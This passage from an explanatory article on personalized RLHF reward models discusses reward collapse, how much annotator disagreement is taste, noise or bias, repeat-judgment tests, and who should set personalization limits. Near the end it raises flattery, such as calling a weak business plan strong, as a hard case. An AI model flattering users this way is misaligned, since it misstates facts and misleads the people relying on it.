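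In this example, personalization is much better overall than a pooled reward, but at first it leaves some of the majority worse off. After five comparisons, about a tenth of the concise group gets detailed answers, when the pooled reward would have given them concise ones nearly every time. After fifteen comparisons, the share falls below 2%. Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement because it helps minorities without harming the majority, which is not quite true here.

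A personalized reward model can also end up giving all users the same reward. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this sometimes happens in variational preference learning because the model ignores z. In the example, everyone would be back at 0.41. They diagnose the problem by pairing a real user with an invented one who makes the opposite choice in every comparison. On a simple dataset about pets, a model with 3 billion parameters gave the two users opposite values of z, but a model with 8 billion gave them the same value. Their fix adds a term to the loss that pushes the two values apart. The diagnosis is useful even without the fix, since any developer can reverse a user's choices and check whether the rewards change.

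Other failures come from the data, since annotators can't show a preference for detail if all the candidate answers are concise. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. People's preferences varied far more than the models' answers. When the researchers drew four answers from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets included one that favored traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values in a single response raised this to 60%.

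Few datasets record several people's judgments of the same pair, so the reward factorization study relied heavily on language models to simulate users. Giving a reward model information about the user also doesn't help much if each kind of user asks only their own kind of question. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, reward models that were given each user's priority, helpfulness or harmlessness, fell below 55% accuracy when users judged the other group's questions.

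### How much of the disagreement is preference

This effort is worthwhile only if people who disagree want different things. To find out, Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, formatting to 20% and 32%, ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

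This is the best evidence for keeping disagreement, but the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts. Two annotators may disagree about answers that differ mainly in length even if neither has a settled preference for long or short answers, and the same annotator might choose differently later in the day.

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they often make up a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people rated from 0 to 100. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings a 10, a 50 and a 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25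 of them (57%) the person had no real preference. This percentage covers only the inconsistent cases, so it doesn't measure how common such answers are in general.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared annotators' ratings of paraphrased prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 15 or less in 70.8%. More consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, and removing the least consistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as proof that inconsistency isn't just noise that averages out. However, part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look both strict and consistent.

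Gârbacea replies that some preferences are more stable than others. People's preferred style of communication is fairly stable, while the depth they want may reasonably depend on the situation. A user might want two lines at work and a full explanation at home, and a reward model that classified this user as "concise" would be wrong at home. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They accept that a person who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth learning, and that people's judgments are probably stable when one response is clearly better.

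### Telling taste from bias

The simplest way to check whether disagreement is noise or preference is to ask the same annotators again. Suppose annotators choose a concise answer over a detailed one 60% of the time. If everyone chooses at random with those odds, a person who sees the same pair twice will make the same choice 52% of the time. If 60% of annotators always want concise answers and 40% always want detailed ones, everyone will repeat their choice. Two different people agree 52% of the time in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires repeated judgments from the same people.

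*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want chatbots to use remembered information about them, reports a small test of this kind. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and made the same choice in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones. If everyone has a true preference about each pair and reports it with a fixed probability, 68% agreement means that they report it correctly 80% of the time. With so few comparisons, the margin of error on the 68% is at least 11 points, but the result suggests that a good deal of disagreement between people would occur even if they all had the same tastes.

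Having annotators repeat their labels can't separate taste from a stable bias, because both produce consistent answers. An annotator who always mistakes detail for accuracy will be consistent, and so will one who reads "helpful" as "informative" while a colleague reads it as "emotionally supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues would resolve that difference in interpretation by rewriting the instructions.

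Annotators' written reasons help a little. About 44% of the judgments in the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected include one. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a neural network that hadn't seen these reasons to find features on which the responses in a pair differ. The features present in a pair matched the annotator's stated reason 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from those absent. But people don't always know why they chose something, and someone swayed by length may sincerely write "more thorough". The reasons people give also depend on what they are asked. In an example from *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people who compared two responses called the one they rejected "a bit unnatural", while people who rated each response separately mostly explained why both were good.

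A stronger test is to let annotators choose again after they learn what they may have missed, such as which sentences are filler or which claims are false. The table gives the expected results for the 60/40 split.

| Source of the split | Same choice when asked again | Choice after learning more | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | 52% | More often the better answer, if there is one | Average over more judgments |
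| Taste | Nearly 100% | Unchanged | Give each user their own weight |
| Mistaking detail for accuracy | Nearly 100% | Often changes | Remove from the reward |
| Different readings of the instructions | Nearly 100% | Unchanged until the instructions change | Rewrite the instructions |

Annotators can also guess from an explanation which answer the researcher hopes for. A control group should therefore choose again without an explanation, and the explanations should cover the faults of both answers.

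### Invariant on some features, faithful on others

If some disagreement is taste and some is bias, a reward model can treat them differently. One way to write such a reward for user u is

r(x, y, u) = q(x, y) + Σ w_uj · z_j(x, y).

Here q is a reward shared by all users and trained with penalties on spurious features. Each z_j is a feature on which the developer lets users differ, and w_uj is user u's weight on it. For example, each user would have a weight for concision but not for a confident tone, so annotators' preference for that tone would not count toward the reward.

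Reward model researchers usually call length spurious, while Gârbacea lists it among the features that clearly suit personalization. These views may be compatible, because the shared reward can be neutral about length while individual users' weights favor longer or shorter responses. A new user still needs a starting weight. Zero suits half of the people in the example, and the pooled 0.41 suits about 60%. Gârbacea suggests that a system unsure of a user's preference should ask.

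Movva and colleagues used a few examples from each annotator to learn how much weight that person gives to selected subjective features, which improved predictions of the person's other choices. For refusals, they relabeled data instead. On LMArena, a public site where people vote between models, responses that refuse a request win 31 percentage points less often, and the votes often favor toxic content. HH-RLHF annotators lean the other way. Movva and colleagues reported that relabeling the LMArena examples involved produced a 37% gain on a safety benchmark with no loss in general performance.

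Nothing suggests that the LMArena voters were careless or confused. They may have wanted what they voted for, and the researchers decided that this preference shouldn't count. That may well be the right decision, but the researchers couldn't have reached it from repeated judgments and written reasons alone.

Gârbacea proposes that users choose style, tone and length, since these mainly affect them. Standards for accuracy and harm to third parties should be the same for everyone, and value-laden topics fall in between, with extra safeguards. The limits should come from open deliberation that people can contest, as laws do. Users should also be able to inspect and correct what a system has learned about them. At present the developer usually sets these limits alone, often by choosing which features to penalize.

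Flattery is a hard case for Gârbacea's rule because it can combine a tone that users may choose with a false claim that the rule forbids. Some users will keep choosing flattery even after someone explains what it does, but telling a user that a weak business plan is strong also misstates the facts. The developer would have to separate the warmth from the false verdict.
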